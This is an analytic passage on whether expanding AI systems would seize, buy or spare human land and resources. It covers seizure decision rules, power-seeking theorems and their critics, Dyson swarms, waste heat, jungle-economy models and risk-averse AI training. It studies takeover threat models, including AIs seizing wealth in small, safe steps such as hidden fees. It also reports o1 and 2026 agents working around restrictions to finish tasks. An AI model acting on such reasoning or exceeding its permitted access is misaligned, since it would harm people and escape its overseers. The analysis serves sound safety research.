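The decision rule shows why a large share is dangerous. The earlier approximation, V/W > q, works only when the holdings are small beside the taker's wealth. In general, if direct costs are negligible, seizure pays when

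q < V/(W + V)

If all AIs act as one taker, the right side is the human share. In year 10 of the growth example, they would then accept a 91% risk of losing everything, so humans could rely little on the small-share argument in the early years.

AIs that own 9% of all wealth may be too weak to win, so their risk of total loss could be higher than 91%. Humans would be in the most danger if AIs grew strong enough to win safely while humans still owned a great deal. *dos capital* suggests that if humans aren't losing their wealth fast enough, AIs may coordinate to seize it while respecting one another's property. It adds that this has often happened to groups with a large share of wealth but little power.

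### Buying instead of seizing

AIs that want human land can also buy it, which costs them very little if the human share is tiny. In year 50 of the example, AI wealth grows by about 149,000 a year and all human holdings are worth 434, so the AIs could buy them all with roughly a day's income. The same purchase would take almost four months' income in year 30 and more than thirty years' income in year 10.

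The option to buy also reduces what an AI gains from seizure. Let P be the price at which the owners would sell. Buying brings the AI V − P, while seizing brings it roughly V − C − qW, so it prefers to seize only if

P > C + qW

If AIs can buy human property, seizing it saves them only the purchase price, even if the property is worth far more to them than to its owners. Suppose human holdings would be worth 10,000 to the AIs in year 50. If the AIs couldn't buy the holdings, they would accept about a 2% risk of losing everything to get them. If the owners will sell for 434, the AIs should accept a risk of only about 0.09%.

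Many landowners would probably be glad to sell. AIs may get more out of a hectare than any human farmer could, and owners who want to spend now may prefer cash to decades of rising rents. A sale at a fair price leaves the human share of wealth the same, but humans then hold money or stock instead of land, and those are easier to take from them later.

Buying fails when owners refuse to sell. Suppose a solar farm needs a thousand adjoining plots, and each owner independently has a 99.5% chance of accepting a good offer. The chance that all of them accept is less than 1%. An owner who knows the rest have sold can demand most of the project's value, and some people will not leave their home at any price. The AIs could build around them or go elsewhere, but if the site is valuable enough, they may prefer to force the sale, perhaps through a tax the owner cannot pay.

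It also fails for the land, water and energy that people need to live. No payment makes up for selling your only source of food unless you can buy food from someone else, and that becomes harder as AIs buy more farmland. Renters are especially exposed. In the case where capital is a poor substitute for land, rents rise 282-fold while total income rises 17-fold, so a tenant whose income grew as fast as total income could afford only about 6% as much land as before. Such tenants could lose their homes and their food supply even if the AIs paid every landowner in full.

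One possible remedy is to forbid humans from selling some minimum amount of land and energy. They could then keep using it however high its price rose, and no generation could sell what its children would need. But the ban would also stop AIs from buying that land, so if they wanted it badly enough, they would have to change the law or seize the land.

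## What land, energy and matter on Earth are worth to an expanding agent

How far AIs would go to get land that nobody will sell them depends on what they could do with it. Today's land prices mostly reflect what humans want from land, so a better starting point is how much energy and matter it could provide, in joules and kilograms.

### Energy and matter on Earth

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At Earth's distance, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, and Earth's disc covers about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the planet receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) gives nearly the same figure.

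Human bodies need very little energy compared with the sunlight reaching Earth. A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day supplies about 100 watts, so eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of that sunlight. Growing their food takes much more, because plants turn little of the light that falls on them into food. If farming converted a thousandth of the light, it would need about half a percent of Earth's sunlight. Machines use far more energy than bodies do. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts world energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, about as much as Earth receives from the Sun in an hour.

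*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites two figures to show that Earth is worth stripping for resources. Each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living things. Both figures come from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000), which estimates how fast self-copying nanorobots could consume the biosphere. For each square metre, Freitas assumes up to 400 watts of visible light over an eight-hour day and 10 kilograms of living matter, with 10⁷ joules in each kilogram.

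The figures are right to within a factor of about three. Averaged over day and night, seasons and weather, each square metre of ground receives about 185 watts, or 1.6 × 10⁷ joules a day. Freitas also estimates the total mass of living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, nearly all of it on land, which would mean over 30 kilograms per square metre instead of 10. At 10 kilograms per square metre, the living things on the world's 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land hold about 1.5 × 10²² joules.

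| Quantity | Amount | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 2.2 billion times the sunlight reaching Earth |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 8,500 times human energy use |
| Human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ W | 25 times human metabolism |
| Human metabolism | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 5 millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth |
| Energy in land biomass | 1.5 × 10²² J | 23 years of human energy use, or 40 microseconds of the Sun's output |

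The last row explains much of the disagreement about whether Earth is worth taking. The biosphere is a huge fuel reserve for an agent about as large as today's world economy, but an agent that has enclosed the Sun collects that much energy in less time than a camera flash lasts.

Living things matter less as raw material. According to Freitas, they contain about 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon, while coal deposits contain at least ten times as much and carbonate rocks about ten thousand times as much. Rebuilding biomass into nanomachines would take around 10⁸ joules per kilogram, ten times what burning it releases, so an agent would need to get most of the energy elsewhere. All living human bodies together weigh roughly 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms and hold as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in about 23 seconds. An agent indifferent to people would gain much more from the land they occupy than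 from their atoms.

The bulk of Earth's matter lies deep underground, and an agent could not use most of it for a long time. Pulling the whole planet apart against its own gravity would take at least 2.2 × 10³² joules. That is equal to all the sunlight that reaches Earth in 40 million years, or the Sun's whole output for about a week. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* recounts the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate that dismantling Jupiter and rearranging its matter around the Sun would take about 800 years of the Sun's output.

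### Why early resources count for more

An agent that reinvests what it takes gains time. Suppose its stock of machines and energy doubles every year. If it seizes resources that it can put to work at once, its whole growth curve moves forward by

log₂(1 + V/K) years

where V is the value of the seized resources and K is the value of the stock it already has.

| Stock the agent already has | Time gained |
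|---|---|
| Equal to what it seizes | 1 year |
| 10 times as much | 50 days |
| 1,000 times as much | 13 hours |
| A million times as much | 45 seconds |

Earth is also where the agents will start, and it already has power stations, factories, mines and roads. Human property is therefore most useful to AIs early on, while they have little else, provided that a shortage of energy or materials is limiting their growth. If they are instead waiting for a better chip design, extra land doesn't speed them up much.

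An agent that wants to settle the universe can lose a lot from even a 45-second delay, because space is expanding and every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Suppose that a month's delay loses one part in ten billion, and that the agent could otherwise reach a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each. It would then lose ten billion stars in a month, or about 170,000 in 45 seconds.

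However, these stars count on both sides of the decision rule. The agent's wealth, W, now includes everything it could eventually reach, and it might lose all of it in a failed seizure. If a 50-day head start is worth about 1.6 parts in ten billion of its future, the agent should not accept a greater risk than that of losing everything. A patient agent would take the head start if it could do so safely, but almost any real danger would deter it.

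An impatient agent that values next year's resources 5% less than this year's loses about 0.7% of everything it cares about in 50 days, so it would accept roughly forty million times as much risk as the patient agent. But it would place almost no value on distant galaxies. Redwood Research adds that impatient AIs have less reason to attempt a takeover, since much of the value may be gone by the time they succeed, and that they are more likely to accept a deal.

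Competition can have a similar effect. If two AIs double their stock every year and one loses a month of growth, it has about 6% less than its rival from then on. That hardly matters if they can agree to divide the Solar System, but it could be decisive if the larger one takes everything.

### Why not mine the asteroids instead?

Space has several advantages over Earth, including that nobody lives there. A solar panel near Earth but above the atmosphere receives about seven times as much light as an average one on the ground, because it has no nights or clouds. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, compared with about 3 million for the Moon and almost nothing for a small asteroid. An agent can also get rid of waste heat more easily in space, since it can keep adding radiators.

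Asteroids are a limited source of energy and matter. A solar panel in the middle of the asteroid belt gets about 185 watts per square metre, no more than the average panel on Earth's surface. The whole belt has about 3% of the Moon's mass, while Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. An agent with modest ambitions could live off asteroids for a long time, but an expanding agent would use them up and turn to the planets.

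Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that space may offer far more energy than Earth, and that computers may be easier to cool there. But they argue that an agent can harvest both places, so it has reason to take Earth's resources too unless doing so would use up more resources than it gains.

An agent with few robots would send them where they earn the most, which might be the Moon. Like the agent's limited attention, this shortage of robots only delays the move to human farmland. The agent could also take human property first, since early on it may find it easier to take over a nearby power station than to build a rocket.

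### Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turn this reasoning into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state, such as a forest, a city or a field of solar panels. At each step, a single agent chooses an action for every region and decides which of its resources to use there. Resources include energy, matter, and tools and techniques that make new actions possible. The agent gives each region's final state a score, adds up the scores and follows the plan with the highest total.

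An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives all of that region's possible states the same score. A human city in such a region could become a desert without changing the agent's total score. The agent acts there only to get resources for use in other regions.

The key idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that may borrow resources from elsewhere but returns all of them and at some point produces extra. The paper's example is building solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. The formal definition is stricter because it requires every step to return whatever it used, so a panel that takes a year to generate the energy used to build it would not qualify.

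They prove three main theorems:

- Theorem 1: if the agent is indifferent to a region, and there is a cheap lunch there that needs only resources its best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
- Theorem 2: if those resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region.
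- Theorem 3: the same is true of an agent that does care about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region.

For example, suppose the agent can score 100 elsewhere without using anything from the human region, and 103 with the region's resources. If it is indifferent to humans, every best plan takes something from them. This is still true if the agent values the best state of the human region only 2 points more than the worst. If the difference is 5 points, Theorem 3 no longer applies, and the agent might or might not leave the region alone.

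"Taking resources" means any action that brings the agent new resources from the region, whether by seizure or purchase. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to trade only while it is not much more powerful than all of humanity.

In their "Bit Universe", a toy example, each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disordered). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

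Suppose there are two regions with four bits each. Humans live in one, which starts as 1011. The agent cares only about the other, which starts as 0000, and scores one point for each 1 there. Without touching the human region, it can burn two of its own bits to turn the other two into 1s and score 2. If it instead burns all four human bits, leaving nothing in the human region, it can turn all four of its own into 1s and score 4.

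Even an agent that cares about the region doesn't preserve it. It turns most of the region's bits into 1s, or burns them if it can use the energy better elsewhere. Humans who liked the pattern 1011 lose it either way. This is a fair warning about agents that care about a place in the wrong way, but the loss looks inevitable in the example because the agent values only the number of 1s.

### What it costs to strip the Earth

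Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone who expects an indifferent superintelligence to leave humans alone has to argue that extracting resources from the region where humans live would use more resources than it yields. They find this implausible, since Earth is rich in energy and humans have easily made a surplus from its resources.

The figures of 10⁷ and 10⁸ joules describe only the yield, not the cost of obtaining it. A hectare holds about 100 tonnes of living matter. If heat sells for $20 a megawatt-hour, burning all of it brings in a one-time sum of about $5,600. Covering the hectare with panels that convert a fifth of the light brings in roughly $97,000 a year if electricity sells for $30 a megawatt-hour, before paying for the panels. Such sums could easily justify clearing an empty field, but they might not justify the cost of removing a family with lawyers and armed neighbours,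 especially if similar land is for sale nearby.

This difficulty doesn't arise in the Bit Universe because burning a bit uses no energy. If burning each human bit used 0.4 units, four bits would still yield a net 2.4 units. If it used 1.2 units, the agent would lose energy on every bit and leave them alone. The toy example therefore illustrates why the energy used in seizure matters, but doesn't help settle whether an agent would gain from seizing human property.

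Similarly, the theorems don't apply to a seizure that uses up ammunition or wrecks machines. The agent never gets those resources back, so the seizure is not a "cheap lunch". The model also leaves out risk. The agent knows what each action will do, so q is zero in the decision rule.

Because of the division into regions, the theorems' main case also leaves out the damage to other owners' trust on which Assadi relies. What happens in a region depends only on its own state and on what the agent does there, so if the agent robs humans in one region, AI owners in another can't become afraid and stop dealing with it. One could treat their trust as a resource that robbery uses up, but then the robbery would no longer be a "cheap lunch".

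Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge several limits of their model. The agent stands outside the world it acts on, so it cannot easily be destroyed, and it always finds the best plan, which no real system could do. The model can include other agents only if the main agent can predict their responses. Value depends only on the final state of the universe, so getting resources early is worth more only if it leads to a better final state.

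### Critics of the theorems

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that such theorems do little to show that AIs are likely to disempower humanity. He finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but unsurprising. As an analogy, he says that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. In his view, nobody needs a theorem to know that an AI that cares nothing for humans may treat them badly.

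To predict a catastrophe from Theorem 3, one would also have to show that the trade-offs are likely to go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. The theorem looks more threatening because it covers agents that do care, but Thorstad points out that almost everyone sometimes moves resources from one place to another. Many people could use more money but don't rob banks, even when they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

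He also asks why designers would give the human region a low weight. In the Bit Universe, they could give it a high weight, and the agent would bring resources to humans from elsewhere. Or they could have an AI estimate how likely humans are to find an action morally acceptable, and ignore any action that scores too low. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would presumably answer that specifying what humans want is the hard part, and that an agent that heavily favours the human region may still rearrange it in ways humans hate. Thorstad accepts that both sides have more to say, but rightly notes that the theorems can't settle the question.

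Thorstad's objections concern whether people will build indifferent agents. According to the small-share argument, humans would be safe even from such agents, and Theorem 2, though unsurprising, is enough to counter that. An indifferent agent will take useful resources if it can do so without lasting loss, however small a part of its wealth they make up. Thorstad's critique doesn't refute this conditional claim, but he gives good reasons to doubt that it predicts how actual AIs will behave.

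In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries not to rely on regions or rules for producing resources. He considers an agent choosing between options when we don't know what it wants. Roughly, an option gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of chances of outcomes. Tarsney proves that agents with randomly chosen aims tend to prefer more power in this sense.

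But he also proves that some options can't be ranked by how much power they offer without knowing something about the agent's aims. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers A, which can rule it out, while an agent that only wants one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome rather than 11%.

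The same distinction applies to land. If an agent can take land and gain new options without losing any, Tarsney's results suggest that it will. If it has to give up trading partners or live with the threat of punishment, it loses some options as it gains others, and the results may not predict what it will do. Tarsney expects his theorems to be most useful for predicting the behaviour of AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. They may be relatively uninformative in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky.

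### Blocking the Sun

If an agent surrounds the Sun with a swarm of collectors, the amount of sunlight it loses by leaving a gap for the Earth depends on how it builds the swarm. The smallest gap follows the Earth around the Sun and lets through only the light that would hit the planet, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Collectors would have to turn edge-on whenever they would otherwise block that light. It would be simpler to leave a ring permanently open along the plane of Earth's orbit. A ring as wide as the Earth looks from the Sun would take up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, some 94,000 times as much as the moving gap.

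Both figures are for a Sun that is a single point of light, but the real Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth. If the collectors form a single layer at Mercury's distance, the gap in it has to be wide enough to let through the rays that travel to Earth from every part of the Sun's disc.

| How the agent spares Earth's light | Loss if the Sun were a point | Loss with a single layer at Mercury's distance |
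|---|---|---|
| Gap that follows the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Permanently open ring | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% |

The larger figures arise because most of the light that passes through the gap misses the Earth. A second layer near Earth's orbit could catch most of that light and bring the loss back towards the smaller figures, but it would take more collectors. Moving the gap would not be too hard either. A collector at Mercury's distance that orbits in the same plane and direction as the Earth would have to turn edge-on for at most six or seven hours every 116 days. But someone has to keep this system working, and broken collectors may drift into the gap.

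If the agent could be punished for shading the Earth, the amount it loses by letting sunlight through determines how large a risk of punishment would deter it. With the gap that loses the least, a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything is enough. With the open ring and a single layer, the risk would have to reach 0.7%.

The agent could also build outside Earth's orbit, where its collectors would cast no shadow on the planet. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that only a sphere outside Earth's orbit could both let life on Earth continue and stay cool enough for its solar cells to work well. But the sphere would send heat back inwards. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a large complete sphere would warm the Earth by 140°C.

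Peters suggests a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22% of the sky at that distance, according to pv magazine, and would produce electricity equal to 4% of the Sun's output, or about 90 million times the sunlight Earth receives, while warming the Earth by less than 3°C. An agent could therefore become enormously rich before it had to choose between more growth and a habitable Earth. But the partial sphere would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon, and the Earth contains several times that much silicon.

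Humans might not get much warning if the agent builds inside Earth's orbit. If the swarm doubles in size every year and covers the sky evenly, the share of Earth's sunlight it blocks rises from 1% to 100% in less than seven years, and half of the loss comes in the final year.

### Waste heat

AIs could also make the Earth uninhabitable by using too much energy on it. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the planet warms until it radiates that heat into space. Fusion and power beamed down from orbit are clean, but they would add heat too. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned about warming from waste heat in 1969.

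Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with a simple energy balance:

ΔT = T × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here T is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin, Q is the waste heat, and 238 is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, both in watts per square metre. Waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible beside the greenhouse effect. Warming of 6°C, which the authors think might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide, would take about 510 times today's waste heat. Earth could start to lose its oceans to space at around 42°C of warming, which would take about 4,300 times today's waste heat.

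| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to 6°C of warming | Years to 42°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 | 840 |
| 10% | 65 | 88 |
| 30% | 24 | 32 |

The formula ignores most climate feedbacks, and Balbi and Lingam think it probably underestimates the warming. For two industrial regions in 2100, it gives 0.36°C, while detailed simulations give 0.44 to 0.54°C. But because growth is exponential, even a large error changes the dates only a little. If machines produced a tenth as much waste heat, an economy growing at 30% a year would reach the same warming only about nine years later.

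Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the Earth anyway. The extra heat comes mainly from light that the ground and clouds would have reflected. Under the same formula, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would still warm it by about 27°C, and it would leave no room for people to live.

Heat also limits how quickly an agent could consume the biosphere. Freitas calculates that nanorobots would need about 20 months to do so without warming the Earth by more than 4°C. Faster ones would release more heat and be easier to detect, which might give humans a chance to stop them.

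Machines can tolerate more heat than people can, so keeping the Earth habitable would limit how much power an AI economy could use there. If it kept warming to 6°C, it could use about 10¹⁶ watts on top of natural sunlight. If it let the surface reach 127°C, it could use about 32 times as much. To spare humans, it would therefore have to give up 97% of the extra power it could use on Earth, but less than a billionth of the power available around the Sun.

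## Limited appetite and slight concern for humans

An AI that already has all the power it can use loses nothing by giving up a billionth of the Sun's output. An AI that always wants more does lose something, but it may accept the loss if it cares about humans even slightly. The absolute-value reply therefore holds only if AIs have unlimited appetite and hardly care about humans at all.

### The jungle economy

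*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy where people get goods by force rather than trade. Everyone has a fixed and well-known rank, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. The economy is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything they could take. This happens if the strongest agent picks the best bundle of goods it can use, the second strongest picks from what remains, and so on down to the weakest.

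Each agent in the model can use only a limited amount. Without this limit, the strongest would take everything. Suppose two AIs and a group of humans divide some land. The humans are the weakest and could use 20 units.

| Land | First AI can use | Second AI can use | First AI gets | Second AI gets | Humans get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No limit | No limit | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
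| 100 | 60 | No limit | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 60 | No limit | 60 | 940 | 0 |

Humans end up with the same amount whether they started with 1 unit or 90, so a small share protects them no better than a large one. Extra land helps them only if both AIs want a limited amount. Tipler's argument holds in that case, since agents with modest needs and a universe to expand into have no use for the Earth. But a single AI with an unlimited appetite leaves humans with nothing, even if a stronger AI already has all it wants.

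In the model, agents lose nothing by taking goods and can't team up. Rubinstein defends the first assumption by noting that the weak may hand over their goods without a fight if everyone knows who is stronger. C and q would then both be zero in the decision rule.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept that people's desire for wealth probably has no limit. They attribute this to a wish for influence, display or status, which they leave out of the model. They also suggest interpreting the model's limit on an agent's holdings as the most that agent can protect. An AI that wanted all 100 units of land but could guard only 60 would leave the other 40 to someone else, at least until it built more guards.

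Since nobody in the jungle pays for anything, the strong also take things they barely value. If a plot is worth 1 to an AI and 100 to the family living there, the family would keep it in a market but lose it in the jungle. *The Market and the Jungle* (Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli, 2026) proves more generally that when people have the same occupations in both economies, the market gets the greatest total value out of the available goods, while the jungle may not.

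An AI with a limited appetite might not give back what it has already taken. *Pareto Efficiency in the Jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2014) models agents who start with their own holdings and finds that the strong may withhold goods from the weak. An AI that controls all 100 units but uses only 60 has no reason to release the other 40. A limited appetite therefore protects humans best if AIs reach their limit before they seize human land.

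### Gans's paperclip maker

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, adds an AI to the jungle. Its only goal is to make paperclips, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

According to Gans's Proposition 1, the AI takes everything if it is stronger than every human and could still use a little more even when it has all the resources. Gans points out that an AI that makes paperclips from metal could invest in technology that makes them from other things. It might then have a use for a forest, which contains hardly any metal. An AI with a limited appetite today may therefore have a much larger one after some research, even though its goal hasn't changed.

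In Proposition 2, the AI must use resources to build up its strength. Each increase in strength lets it rob slightly stronger humans, and it takes everything if every increase brings in more resources than it uses. Suppose humans hold 100 units, spread evenly over a ranking from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest), and reaching strength s uses 40s² units. Even the last increase is worthwhile, so the AI takes all 100 units and uses 40. If reaching strength s uses 100s² units instead, the AI stops halfway. It takes 50 units, uses 25, and leaves the stronger half of humanity alone.

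The AI's own wealth doesn't affect where it stops. An AI that started with a million units would stop at the same point, as long as it could always use more. But Gans's AI starts with nothing, so it also has to fund each seizure with what it has already taken. It can start only if it can rob the weakest humans without spending anything.

Proposition 3 is more reassuring. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. That specialist would become stronger than the paperclip maker and take its resources, which is the same danger the paperclip maker poses to humans, so the paperclip maker never switches it on. It can still employ research AIs, because they can't take anything from it. Gans concludes that AIs like the paperclip maker would remain too weak to rob anyone and would have to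 trade for what they want.

The first assumption is doubtful. Gans accepts that Proposition 2 applies again if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal. He leaves open whether this is possible. Governments or companies might also build power-seeking AIs. And if AIs already run the factories, power stations and police, they may need little extra strength to take what humans own.

### Would AIs stop when they had enough?

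Giving an AI a modest goal may not limit its appetite. Gans repeats Bostrom's argument that an AI told to make a million paperclips can never be completely sure it has succeeded, so it might keep making more or spend ever more resources counting them.

However, removing the remaining doubt is worth very little to the AI. If it is 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded, removing all doubt raises its chance of success by only one in a million. The AI should therefore stop if seizing the Earth carries a greater than one-in-a-million risk of losing the paperclips.

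Yudkowsky doubts that companies would build easily satisfied AIs. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or one of a dozen startups would carry on, because an easygoing AI is not the most profitable kind.

This is a good argument that companies will build AIs that work hard on what they are told to do, but a weaker argument that these AIs will want resources for themselves. An AI can work all night on a bug and want nothing more once it has fixed it. Yudkowsky's main example is OpenAI's o1 model. In a security test, the program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found an unintended way to start it and make it print the answer. In 2026, AI companies reported more incidents in which agents worked around restrictions to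 finish their tasks. These incidents are good evidence of persistence but weak evidence of an appetite for resources, because the agents sought access or information for a particular task. It would be more worrying if they kept acquiring resources after the task was done.

Yudkowsky also compares AIs to the chess program Stockfish, which plays to keep every pawn. He says that a version that let its opponent have a pawn or two once it was sure of winning would be no simpler to build. A commenter offered a counterexample, HexHex, which was trained only to win at the board game Hex. Once it is certain to win, it doesn't try to win quickly. When its developers penalised slow wins, it played no differently or played worse. Simple training can therefore produce an agent that has nothing more to gain once it is sure of winning, although HexHex doesn't let its opponent win either.

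Even if most AIs were easily satisfied, a few might not be. Yudkowsky notes that some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going. Suppose AIs with 99.9% of all AI wealth are content with what they have, while the rest reinvest everything and double their wealth each year. After ten years, the second group owns just over half. The contented AIs would have good reason to stop the others, who might rob them next, but they would need to act while they were still stronger.

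In a more technical argument, Yudkowsky says that a satisficer, an agent that accepts any result that is good enough, may build an AI that always wants more. Building one may itself be a good enough way to reach the satisficer's goal, and for a lazy AI it may be the easiest. Gans's Proposition 3 suggests the reply that building such an AI is risky because it might take its maker's resources. But this risk only deters a satisficer that still has something to lose after reaching its goal. A satisficer that wants only a million paperclips by Friday, for example, has no reason to worry about what the new AI does after that.

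### AIs that avoid gambling

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AIs that always prefer more resources but are very reluctant to gamble for them. In their main example, an AI values wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This AI assigns a value of 0.63 to a hundred dollars, 0.99995 to a thousand dollars, and 1 to the whole universe. Suppose it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would have nothing if it failed. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it, an offer of $394 is enough to make it cooperate. An AI in the same position that valued every dollar equally would need an offer of about 98% of the universe.

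Such an AI also becomes much less willing to risk its own property as it grows richer. If a failed seizure would cost it everything, the highest chance of failure it will accept is e^(−0.01W), however valuable the property it could seize. That is 37% for an AI with $100, about 1 in 22,000 for an AI with $1,000 and about 1 in 500 million for an AI with $2,000. Humans get far more protection from this than they would from an AI that values the logarithm of its wealth.

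But a risk-averse AI will still seize property if doing so is safe, because it always prefers more to less. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments won't restrain an AI that is almost certain to win, and hope to make deals with earlier, less powerful AIs. They also warn that an AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. This is a problem for human property because AIs could take much of it in small, safe steps, such as a hidden fee or a minor change to a land register.

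It also matters which AIs end up rich. Thornley and MacAskill expect risk-averse AIs to avoid risky investments so strongly that they could hardly grow their wealth. This makes them safer, but if other AIs are willing to take risks, those AIs will probably come to own most of the economy.

Yudkowsky's objection that satisficers may not stay satisficers has less force here. The AI's preferences are unusual but consistent, so nobody can exploit it through a series of trades it would accept individually. If it turns down a gamble once, it also turns down a package of many independent copies of that gamble. Thornley and MacAskill therefore see little reason for it to change its preferences after thinking them over.

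Researchers have started to test whether they can train such preferences. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as though they were always given such a description. In one test question, a model must imagine that it has $70,000 and choose between an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 78% chance of winning $890,000. With either choice, it loses the $70,000 if it doesn't win, and the intended answer is the smaller prize.

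The results were promising but uneven. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose as intended 90% and 95% of the time, while models trained directly on the original questions did so 46% to 57% of the time. The two Gemma models adopted the character more readily, but the larger one became too cautious when a gamble was only slightly better than the safe option. All four models also became more likely to choose immediate rewards. The choices were hypothetical, and Thornley and MacAskill note that nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over the world.

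A more modest approach is to give AIs what they want when doing so takes few resources. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) considers an AI that mostly wants to help but does sloppy safety work because it also wants a high score. If developers satisfied that desire, the AI might concentrate on the work. The proposal is mainly for AIs that can't yet plausibly overpower their developers, and it wouldn't help with an AI that wants unlimited land or energy.

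### Why a little concern might be enough

The small size of human holdings helps protect them if AIs care about humans. Diminishing returns to wealth alone don't protect humans, because as an AI gets richer, both the gain from seizure and its cost matter less to it. Its concern for humans need not shrink in the same way. Suppose an AI values the logarithm of its wealth and places a value of 0.001 on leaving humans alone. If it owns 100 units, seizing human holdings worth 1 unit adds about 0.01, so it seizes them. If it owns a million units, seizing them adds only about 0.000001, so it leaves them alone. It stops seizing them once its wealth exceeds about 1,000 units.

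By contrast, an AI that values every unit of wealth equally and would give up at most half a unit to spare humans takes human holdings worth one unit however rich it is, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Theorem 3 predicts. Growth therefore helps humans if AIs have diminishing returns from their other goals or devote a fixed fraction of their wealth to humans, but not if they devote a fixed amount.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. Even a tiny amount of kindness, by which he means caring about what existing weak agents want, could outweigh that gain. He thinks humans together would give far more than a millionth of their resources to respecting the preferences of weaker agents, and finds it odd to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind. AIs' preferences are likely to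 be a messy mixture, so some part may well be kind, and there is little reason for training to remove a concern that takes so few resources to satisfy.

Yudkowsky asks why the Solar System would need to be large if someone could make an AI care about humans. Powering human bodies would take only about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But a larger supply reduces how much the AI must care, because an AI with all the Sun's light would give up a fraction of its supply two billion times smaller. This doesn't help if the AI doesn't care at all, which is Yudkowsky's main point, but it could matter greatly if the AI cares only slightly.

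In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky traces human kindness to a series of accidents, such as people's need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another, and doesn't expect AI training to repeat them. Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes kindness look easier to produce, and that AIs have other reasons to be kind, since they learn to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for seeming kind. He takes more seriously the worry that developers keep training AIs as they get smarter, whereas evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever. He agrees that kindness would eventually disappear if it were a serious handicap in training.

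Soares mainly doubts that an AI would care about humans in the right way. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping them become creatures that understand friendship. An AI might likewise prefer to turn humans into something it likes better, or grant foolish wishes that ruin them. Christiano answers that people who saw that a weaker species hated their help would try something else. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that AIs might change humans instead of killing them.

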